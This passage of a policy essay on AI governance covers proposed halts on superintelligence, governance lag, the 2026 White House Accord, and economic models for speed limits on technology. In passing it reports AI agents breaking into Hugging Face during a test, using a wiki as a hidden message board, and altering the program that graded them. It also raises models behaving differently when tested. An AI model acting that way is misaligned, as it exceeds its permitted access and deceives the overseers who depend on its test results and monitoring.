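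In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a one-sentence statement that attracted much wider support. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and American political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The statement set no limits on chips or training, which probably made it easier to sign. Many people who want a ban on superintelligence might reject a rule that applied to a university laboratory with 17 H100s.

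### Could inspectors check it?

The nearest successful precedent is probably the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. Each could also inspect the other's sites at short notice, at first up to 20 times a year.

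American inspectors lived for years outside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia. The factory was allowed to make one long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so the inspectors measured and X-rayed large containers leaving the site. Inspectors of AI data centres would have a similar problem because forbidden training can look like permitted use, and they could not tell the two apart by measuring the equipment from the outside.

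| | 1987 missile treaty | MIRI's draft halt |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | A few thousand missiles, and their launchers | Millions of chips |
| What stays legal | Missiles with other ranges | Existing models and small training runs |
| What inspectors might confuse | Parts of banned and permitted missiles | Training a model and serving customers |
| What could make the limit outdated | Very little | Better algorithms and faster chips |
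| Who loses business | A few arms factories | Some of the world's most valuable companies |

Inspectors would have to count chips extremely accurately. If the world had 10 million H100s and inspectors tracked 99.9 per cent of them, they would still miss 10,000. A cheating government could use those to reach the 10²⁴ limit in about three days. However, MIRI set its limit far below the frontier partly to allow for cheating. The same hidden chips would need about four years to match the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4.

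Better algorithms would shrink that safety margin. After two years of progress at Epoch AI's central rate, the hidden chips could produce a model as good as Grok 4 in about six months. The halt therefore depends on slowing research into algorithms, which is the hardest part to verify because a small team could work on new methods without a data centre. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right that researchers need large experiments to find and prove the most important improvements, a limit on computing would slow those too.

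The missile treaty also shows what happens when inspections stop. They ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. Despite the eventual cheating, the treaty was useful because it had kept a whole class of missiles out of Europe for most of that time. Cheating on an AI agreement might do more harm, since a country that secretly trained a much stronger model could gain more than it would from a few extra missiles.

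### Other objections to a halt

Critics also worry about giving an international body so much power over computing. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and using controls only where the risk justifies acting in advance. MIRI's 16-chip threshold fits that advice poorly, because it would cover many universities and small companies that pose no danger today. A higher threshold would be less intrusive but would leave a smaller safety margin if some cheating went undetected, so the choice depends on how likely disaster seems.

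Enforcing the agreement militarily is the most dangerous part of the proposal. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and an attack by one on the other's data centres could start the kind of war an agreement is supposed to prevent. Supporters can reply that once both had agreed, the threat would mainly deter smaller countries. Denying chips to countries that refused to join would be safer, and American export controls suggest it would at least slow them down.

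People would also lose any benefits from stronger models, perhaps including new medicines. Yudkowsky and Soares think almost any delay is worth it if the alternative is extinction. Someone who puts that risk at 1 per cent may reasonably disagree, especially about a halt with no planned end. A halt would not remove the open-weight models people have already copied, but its main purpose is to prevent much stronger ones.

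The most common objection to such limits is that the United States and China would never agree to them. In September 2026 an agreement looked impossible, but so did one between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983, when Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks. Those two countries signed a missile treaty four years later. However, they were negotiating over weapons they had already built and understood, while American and Chinese leaders do not yet agree on what superintelligence is or how dangerous it would be.

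### Smaller agreements

Other governments have mostly proposed steps that require less trust. Al Jazeera reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on 23 November for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web noted that the agreement set no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

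British prime minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, according to his office. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. The G20 is a more promising place to negotiate than Paris because the United States and China both belong to it, but it normally acts by consensus, so either country could weaken the text.

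None of these initiatives would limit training or chips. The channel for AI incidents resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. They did not agree to limit their long-range nuclear weapons until 1972, when both could count missile silos from satellites. AI inspectors have no equally reliable method yet. In the discussion with Leicht, Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and argues that investment in it will be critical to any slowdown. American and Chinese researchers could start testing verification methods on a few data centres now, before their governments agree on any limits.

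## How quickly have rules changed what AI companies do?

No international agreement limits AI development yet, so rules that change what developers do have to come from a single country, an American state or the European Union. Governance lag is the time between officials recognising a problem and companies changing their behaviour because of a rule. In between, officials have to adopt the rule and bring it into force, and a long delay at any stage can make the rule late.

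### When each rule took effect

Deciding when the lag starts takes some judgement, because somebody has usually worried about a problem before officials did. The lag for the three state laws in the table starts on 30 May 2023, when the heads of three frontier developers signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The lag for the EU AI Act starts with the first official text to propose rules on the subject, and the lag for the White House Accord starts when OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

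| Rule | Problem recognised | Rule adopted | Rule in force | Change in conduct | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | November 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Safety and copyright documents from August 2025 | 45 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | February 2020 | May 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028, postponed from August 2026 and August 2027 | Due on those dates | At least 94 months |
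| California's SB 53 | May 2023 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Safety frameworks, January 2026 | 31 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | May 2023 | December 2025 | January 2027 | Due January 2027 | 43 months |
| Illinois's SB 315 | May 2023 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Due January 2027, audits from 2028 | 43 months, or 55 for audits |
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | 20 March 2023 | 30 March 2023 | At once | OpenAI blocked Italian users, 31 March 2023 | 11 days |
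| White House Accord | July 2026 | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | First steps due 31 December 2026 | 5 months |

California's legislators took 28 months to agree on a law, partly because Governor Newsom vetoed their first attempt. Companies then had three months to prepare. New York took 31 months to adopt the RAISE Act and gave companies another year to comply. The EU spent 51 months writing its rules for high-risk uses of AI, and companies will have at least 43 more before they must comply.

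The Accord looks quick mainly because its lag is counted from a later date than the state laws' lags. It would have taken 43 months, as long as the RAISE Act, if counted from the same 2023 warning.

### Who wanted Europe's delay

Companies originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply with most of the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as helping to decide who gets a job or a loan. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. The amendment that delayed the deadlines came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the old deadline.

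In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, publicly called for a two-year pause in the law. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had asked for a pause the month before. A European Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause. But in November, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission itself proposed a delay.

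The official reason was that companies needed technical standards and guidance that did not exist yet, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Europe's standards bodies had indeed missed an April 2025 deadline. Governments were late too. Only eight member states had named a contact point for enforcement by March 2026, seven months after they were supposed to, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

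Lobbying and missing standards both pushed toward a delay, so it is hard to separate their effects. The rules for general-purpose models offer some evidence. The executives wanted those postponed too, but the Commission had a code of practice ready in July 2025 and kept to its timetable. Companies therefore seem to have won a delay only where officials were unprepared. If so, governments could shorten the lag by paying for standards earlier, whatever companies want.

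### Publishing a document and changing a decision

The new laws have so far mostly produced documents. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline for such reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add yearly independent audits. Several companies had already published frameworks because they had promised to at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. SB 53 mainly changed this by making it illegal for a company to ignore its own framework.

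The first public dispute over this came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models so good at hacking. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. The dispute was almost entirely about what OpenAI had promised rather than whether the model was safe to release. A company that writes its own framework can avoid disputes like this by promising less.

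The penalties are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, an amount Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can fine a company for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model.

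The EU has started by asking AI companies for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes them as the first use of the EU's new powers, weeks after the security incidents at leading developers. More than 30 companies received a request, but according to Cornelißen most had not already been talking to the Commission, and the Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them.

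The law requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and one case shows both the value and the limits of such duties. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Its leaders had reportedly known for weeks. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received a report, but it would not say when.

Privacy law has already changed how companies train models. In June 2024 Meta postponed plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts after Ireland's data protection regulator objected, but it went ahead in 2025. In August 2024 the regulator took X to court, and within days X agreed to stop using some Europeans' posts to train its model Grok. Both changes concerned which data the companies could use, and neither made a company train a less capable model.

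### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have a committee of independent directors make sure problems are fixed. Companies should also prevent their models from breaking into other people's systems, since models from three of the signatories had recently done so or come close to doing so.

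The Accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on them with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
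| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The Accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms similarly and adds that companies were to press ahead.

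Companies agreed to outside audits a year before any state law will require them. The promise will have changed what a company does if an auditor finds a fault and the company holds back a model until the fault is fixed. A published list of auditors would show only that the companies had met the deadline.

### How well companies kept earlier promises

The nearest precedent is a set of promises that 16 companies made to the Biden White House, starting in July 2023. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored the companies on these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the eight promises into 30 more specific actions and looked for public evidence that each company had taken them. The average score was 52 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 per cent.

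Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This probably exaggerates how badly they behaved, because companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, and the method counts undisclosed actions as not taken. The scores are more convincing for promises to publish something, such as a report on what a model can do.

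Safety frameworks do worse than the 2023 promises. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The results ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best part of every rival's framework would still have scored only 52 per cent. Most frameworks also did not specify a capability level at which the company would pause development. A framework without such a level can satisfy a law that requires publication, even if it never delays a model.

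The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies on a wider range of practices. In its winter 2025 *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade of the eight companies, a C+. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and its choice of questions reflects that, but the panel ranked the companies similarly to the other studies.

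These studies measure different things, so their percentages and grades cannot be averaged. None of them observed a decision to train or release a model. They all rely mostly on what companies choose to make public. The outside auditors promised in the Accord could overcome this weakness if companies let them publish what they find.

### Why two orders worked so fast

A fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, their payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. The service returned on 28 April 2023 with an age check, clearer privacy information and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training.

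An American order in June 2026 worked even faster. According to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and one of its newest models was unavailable within hours. The department ordered the company to deny foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign staff. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut both models off for everyone to make sure it complied.

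Neither government needed a new law. Italy used the EU's general privacy law, and the Commerce Department used export controls (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Each order went to one company that controlled its own servers, so nobody had to find and inspect thousands of users. Refusal would also have been expensive. OpenAI risked a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue and the loss of a large market.

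Having few companies to regulate was not enough by itself to bring quick change. SB 53 applies to only a handful of large developers, but legislators had to write it first. The Accord covers six companies but carries no threat against them. The European Commission now has few companies to regulate, a law already in place and the power to threaten them, so its next step could be much faster than the 57 months it took to obtain its powers over general-purpose models. But it would normally have to hold talks with a company before ordering anything.

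The short lags also exclude the time it took to create the powers. The Commission proposed the privacy law in January 2012, and it applied from May 2018, more than six years later. Italy could act in ten days because European legislators had already passed a law broad enough to cover a product that did not yet exist.

Both orders were narrow and brief. Kreitmeir and Raschky found in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days, then recovered as people used software to hide their location. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The government had not published the Fable 5 order when Just Security examined it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so outsiders could not judge the government's reasons. A government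 can evidently force a product's withdrawal in a day, but neither order stopped companies from training new models.

### How fast the technology moves meanwhile

A three-year lag does more damage if the technology changes quickly. METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers.

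The public evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many test results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the present speed-up to AI's help with research.

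Readers cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate of 1.4 also matters for legislators, who have to regulate the whole industry. But even at 1.4 times the old rate, a three-year lag would allow for what used to be more than four years of progress. At METR's central estimate, it would allow for almost six.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, reasons that the researchers themselves must be working far more than twice as fast. A model's capability depends on both computing power and methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better methods takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, labour must increase by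 the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra's model is very simple, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, while legislators have had no comparable speed-up.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) extends the trend and projects full recursive self-improvement in less than a year, though he calls this a naive extrapolation. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but one year of data from one company is a weak basis for such a forecast.

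Voluntary rules avoid the time needed to pass a law, but companies can also be slow to recognise that their own rules apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also thinks Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

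### Sixty-four times what?

Suppose a rule takes 36 months to come into effect and some measure of AI capability doubles every six months. The measure would double six times in that period, so a rule designed for the models of the first month would apply to models that score 64 times as high. Halving the lag to 18 months would leave three doublings, and the models would score only eight times as high, so shortening a lag helps much more than proportionally.

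| Time for capability to double | Change during a 12-month lag | Change during a 36-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 35 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 64 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 512 times |

The best-known measure that follows this pattern is the length of the software tasks that models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. According to Understanding AI, GPT-4 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2023, and GPT-5 managed tasks of about three hours in August 2025. That is a 45-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling about every five months. California also took about 29 months to turn the 2023 warning into a law.

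METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* describes a 2026 update in which the trend since 2024 is much faster. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also found a doubling time of under three months on a separate set of programming problems. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

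The harm a model could cause does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks it can handle. METR counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time, but many harmful projects need a much higher success rate. If a cyberattack takes 20 steps and fails when any step fails, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will succeed in 12 per cent of its attempts. Halving the error rate per step to 5 per cent triples the success rate to 36 per cent, and cutting it to 1 per cent raises the success rate to 82 per cent.

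In other cases, the harm hardly changes as capabilities grow. A model that already writes convincing fraudulent emails is hardly more dangerous if it can work for eight hours instead of four. Defenders can use better models too, and if they find and fix flaws before attackers do, successful attacks could become rarer even as capabilities grow. Legislators therefore need to know which abilities are dangerous and how close models are to having them, which a general index of capability cannot show.

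Businesses also adopt AI more slowly than its capabilities improve. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7 per cent of American businesses used AI in September 2023 and about 9 per cent two years later. Over the same period, the length of tasks that models could complete grew many times over. Companies have to retrain staff, connect the software to their records and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares this to electricity, which took decades to make factories much more productive because owners first had to redesign them.

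Legislators therefore have more time for some problems than for others. Discrimination in hiring grows as more employers adopt AI, so a law that takes three years to pass can still arrive before most of the harm. But a dangerous ability can cause harm with only one user, or none. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer could have misused them. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would have applied too late, even if legislators had passed it years earlier.

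## Should governments act early or wait until they know more?

Legislators who want a rule in place before a danger appears must write it while they know little about that danger. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. Once they know, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

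Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986, first published in 1980) argues that people have by far the most choice when they first introduce a technology, because equipment, investment and habits soon fix early decisions in place. The essay describes a tomato-harvesting machine that cost more than $50,000 and so suited only large farms. As a result, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. But Winner notes that engineers later added electronic sorters, which changed the balance of wealth and power again, so an important choice was still open after the basic machine existed. Similarly, a court that has never used AI can still refuse it, even though ChatGPT is four years old.

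Collingridge thought governments could ease the dilemma by favouring technologies that are cheap to correct. Genus and Stirling list the features that worried him: long lead times, very large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI has most of them. He also warned that suppliers may build to meet optimistic forecasts of demand, and that customers then use more because the supply exists. Anthropic's computing contracts, some of which run to 2045, could have that effect.

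The dilemma is not always severe. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, notes that a new engine usually emits familiar pollutants, so regulators can predict much of the harm. The harms of nuclear power and aviation are harder to predict, but skilled organisations run a limited number of facilities and build precautions into equipment and training. The article places AI among the difficult cases, because the term covers so many activities that a law on "AI" could easily include too many or too few of them. That seems too pessimistic about frontier training, which takes place at a few large sites. AI's bigger disadvantage is political, because many people oppose strict limits on it, whereas hardly anyone opposed strict nuclear safety in principle.

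### How a speed limit would work

*Technology Speed Limits*, a 2026 paper by MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo, presents a mathematical model of the choice between acting and waiting. In the model, people learn about a technology's benefits and harms both by expanding it and by waiting, since some effects take time to appear. The technology's scale can rise or stay level but never fall, so nobody can undo a mistaken expansion. Holding back sacrifices some benefits but keeps open the option to stop.

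A simple example shows what that option is worth. Suppose a technology in full use has an 80 per cent chance of bringing society 10 units of benefit a year and a 20 per cent chance of doing 30 units of harm a year. Full use is then worth 2 units a year on average, which seems to justify starting at once. The table compares starting at once with some alternatives over ten years.

| Choice in the first year | What happens next | Expected total |
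|---|---|---|
| Full use | Nobody can undo it | 20 |
| No use | People learn the truth and expand only if it is good | 72 |
| No use | People learn nothing and expand anyway | 18 |
| One-tenth use | People learn the truth and expand only if it is good, but cannot undo the first tenth | 67 |
| Full use | People learn the truth and can undo it if it is harmful | 74 |

Waiting a year loses 2 units if people learn nothing and gains 52 if they learn the truth. Waiting is therefore better than full use if the chance of learning the truth that year is above about 4 per cent. For a company that would bear only a third of the losses, that chance would have to be 33 per cent before waiting was worthwhile. If people could undo full use, society would do best to start immediately.

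In the model, θ is 1 if the technology is good and 0 if it is harmful, and lₜ is its scale in period t. Society's gain is v(θ, lₜ), which rises with scale when θ is 1 and falls when θ is 0. Scale cannot fall from one period to the next, so lₜ ≥ lₜ₋₁. The company's gain is g(v), where g is increasing and convex, so the company weighs gains more heavily relative to losses than society does.

The regulator first works out what scale it would choose in each period if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows. These scales, l̄ₜ, maximise the expected value of Σ βᵗ⁻¹v(θ, lₜ), where β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later gains count for less. The regulator then lets the company choose any scale up to l̄ₜ without charge and sets a prohibitive penalty for exceeding it. As evidence arrives, the regulator can raise the limit faster, more slowly or not at all.

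Koh and Sanguanmoo's main result is that this adaptive speed limit gives society the best guaranteed outcome, whatever extra information the company has and however willing it is to take risks. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, so if it stays below the limit, it must have learned something worrying, and society would want to be at least as cautious. The regulator therefore only needs to stop the company from going too fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the regulator would later have reason to replace any other policy that gives the same guarantee.

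The result depends on strong assumptions. The model has a single company, so it leaves out rivals at home and abroad, and it requires a regulator that can measure scale and enforce the limit. The theory alone does not determine how strict the limit should be, because that depends on how likely harm seemed at the start. If the chance of harm in the example were 2 per cent instead of 20, immediate full use would be worth 92 units and waiting for the truth 88. People who disagree about the danger could therefore accept the theory and still want very different limits.

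Scale is also easier to reduce in some cases than the model assumes. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes how Anthropic disabled two AI models within hours of a government order. The assumption fits open-weight models better.

Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause premature, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. That is reasonable, but a risky decision can be unwise even if it turns out well. They also wrote before the Hugging Face incident became public. Governments that use an adaptive limit should adjust it in response to such evidence, even when the damage is small.

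Slowing down can also give people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model so that a harmful technology may become good as researchers find remedies, though remedies are harder to find at a larger scale. A speed limit is still the best policy in this version, but the regulator has to account for how quickly safety research progresses. A pause would be worth less if nobody did safety research during it.

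### One limit or many?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) also recommends gradual adoption, typically slow at first and faster later. Its model differs in two ways that matter for policy. People learn about the danger only as time passes, not by using the technology more widely. The technology also spreads through many sectors, some of which could suffer much more damage than others.

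Each sector should adopt the technology once the damage it could do there falls below a threshold. Under the formula in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024), that threshold rises as people become less worried about a disaster and as the new technology becomes more productive than the old one. A company that writes advertisements might adopt AI this year, while a power grid operator waits.

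Their most surprising result is that a faster-growing technology can justify slower adoption, whereas many people argue that governments must not hold AI back because it is improving so fast. In their model, this happens when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. By waiting, people give up benefits now, while the technology is still weak, but a mistake would do its damage later, when the technology is much stronger.

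Companies adopt AI too quickly when other people bear some of the damage. A single tax on AI would help but generally not be enough, because it would be too high for safe uses or too low for dangerous ones. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the best policy might combine a tax on machine learning with restrictions in particular sectors.

The two models differ on the value of trials. A small hospital trial could prevent a much larger mistake if people learn by doing as well as by waiting, but it adds danger and teaches nothing if they learn only by waiting. The Hugging Face incident suggests that both kinds of learning matter. OpenAI discovered what its agents could do by running them, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May and did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Small, closely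 watched tests with time to study the results therefore seem better than rapid expansion or waiting without experiments.

### When waiting makes the industry stronger

The word "wait" can mislead people who apply these models to politics. In both models, waiting means holding the technology back, but a government that waits to regulate usually lets companies expand in the meantime. The models also assume that the regulator can still impose a limit after it learns of a danger. If the industry has become more powerful by then, the regulator may not be able to.

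In the earlier example, the value of starting small depends on whether the government can stop the expansion later. Starting at one-tenth scale was worth 67 units because the government could stop there if the technology proved harmful. If the industry used its early profits to defeat half of all attempts to stop the expansion, and then expanded fully, the small start would be worth only about 43 units. If the government could never stop the expansion, the small start would be worth 18 units, slightly less than full use from the beginning.

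Lock-in and momentum would make AI harder to limit later, and a shift of expertise to industry could too. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, argues that AI is moving economic and political power from governments to companies. About 70 per cent of people who finish a PhD in AI now go into industry, compared with about 20 per cent two decades ago. A government that waits may therefore learn more about AI but still fall further behind the companies it wants to regulate.

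However, early rules can become hard to change too. *The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI* cites the US National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, and argues that the law's disadvantages were obvious almost from the start, but legislators did little to correct them for decades. Consultants, auditors and large companies that can afford to comply may come to prefer a bad rule to a new one. An expiry date would force legislators to review the rule, but it would also give the industry a fixed date to lobby for its removal.

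Governments can also prepare without setting a limit yet. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that officials who wait to build their capacity until the risks and benefits are unmistakable will probably be too late. Hiring engineers and developing tests would be useful whether or not AI turned out to be dangerous. This is the least controversial reason to act early, but expert officials still need legal powers.

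### Strict limits now

The case for strict limits now is strongest for irreversible harm. If a sufficiently capable AI system escaped human control, legislators might not get a second chance to act. Early limits would also take effect before companies made their next round of investments, which they would otherwise fight to protect. In *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, Scott (2026) describes an open letter in which Yoshua Bengio asks workers at frontier companies to consider leaving. Scott connects the letter with efforts to slow the release of unsafe models so that researchers can design safer ones and regulation can catch up.

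The main objection to acting early is that nobody knows where to set the limit. A permanent limit at the level of GPT-4 in 2023 would have prevented all the useful work later models have done, and much of what researchers have learned about dangerous behaviour. Definitions also become outdated. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that scientists easily got around clumsy bans on cloning and stem-cell research as their methods changed. A strict limit on new frontier models is easier to defend than one on all AI, and it should include a way to raise the limit if safety improves.

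### Rules that tighten automatically

Legislators could instead pass a law now that applies only if a model passes a test for a dangerous ability. Its developer might then have to stop training stronger models until outside inspectors approve its safeguards. People who think such abilities are far away can support the law because they expect it to impose little burden, while people who think they are close get a limit before the danger arrives. Legislators would also have the years of debate before a warning, so the delay after one could be weeks.

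Stock exchanges already use rules like this. After the crash of October 1987, the New York Stock Exchange introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that people wrote the rule while they were calm, so nobody has to decide in a panic. Under a similar rule for banks, a supervisor steps in if a bank's capital falls below a published ratio.

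Circuit breakers also show how such rules can go out of date. Under the 1988 rule, a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, then about 12 per cent, stopped trading. The exchange later raised the thresholds, but share prices rose much faster. In October 1997 it closed early after a fall of only about 7 per cent, and the next year it switched from points to percentages. A limit on AI based on computing power would instead become too loose over time, since better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount.

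Tests for dangerous abilities will also give some wrong results. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but also flags 10 per cent of safe ones. About two-thirds of the models it flags would be safe. An automatic stop should therefore be short, with a quick appeal and a more careful second test. Missed dangerous models are harder to fix, because a capable model might recognise a test and behave differently. In the incidents at OpenAI, agents altered the program that was grading them.

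The more serious objection is that a threshold still depends on human judgement, which Rosenbacke and colleagues say moves into choosing, measuring and checking the trigger. Anthropic, for example, decided for itself when it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Legislators can also change a rule before it takes effect, as the EU did with its rules for high-risk uses. Automatic rules would work best if somebody outside the company measured the trigger and legislators had to vote publicly to loosen it.

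### Steps one company can take alone

Rosenbacke and colleagues think proposals stall because people try to settle every detail first. They suggest that a company start by publishing information about how it works, which it can do without its rivals' permission. The company would name who can stop a training run or release, record who made each important decision and who challenged it, and publish how long each model took to build and how long independent experts took to check it. It would also say in advance which checks it must finish before its next major step. A contract giving outsiders the power to stop the company would come later, followed by a law.

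The best argument for this approach is that a company can start next week without slowing down. Useful rules have also grown from voluntary ones. The New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined members when rumours spread and could expel those that failed. It opened in 1853, ten years before Congress created federal bank supervision. But ten years would be a very long wait for AI rules. A company could also publish all this information without changing any of its decisions.

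Rosenbacke and colleagues support their approach with a collection of fifty older mechanisms, from the Roman veto to the power of attorney. They ranked the mechanisms by how familiar they thought each was and labeled each with the part of their argument it illustrates.

| What the mechanism mainly illustrates | Number |
|---|---|
| Who inside an organisation can say no | 14 |
| Who outside it checks the decision | 13 |
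| How checking can keep up with building | 10 |
| Why the answers should be public | 5 |
| The whole argument | 8 |

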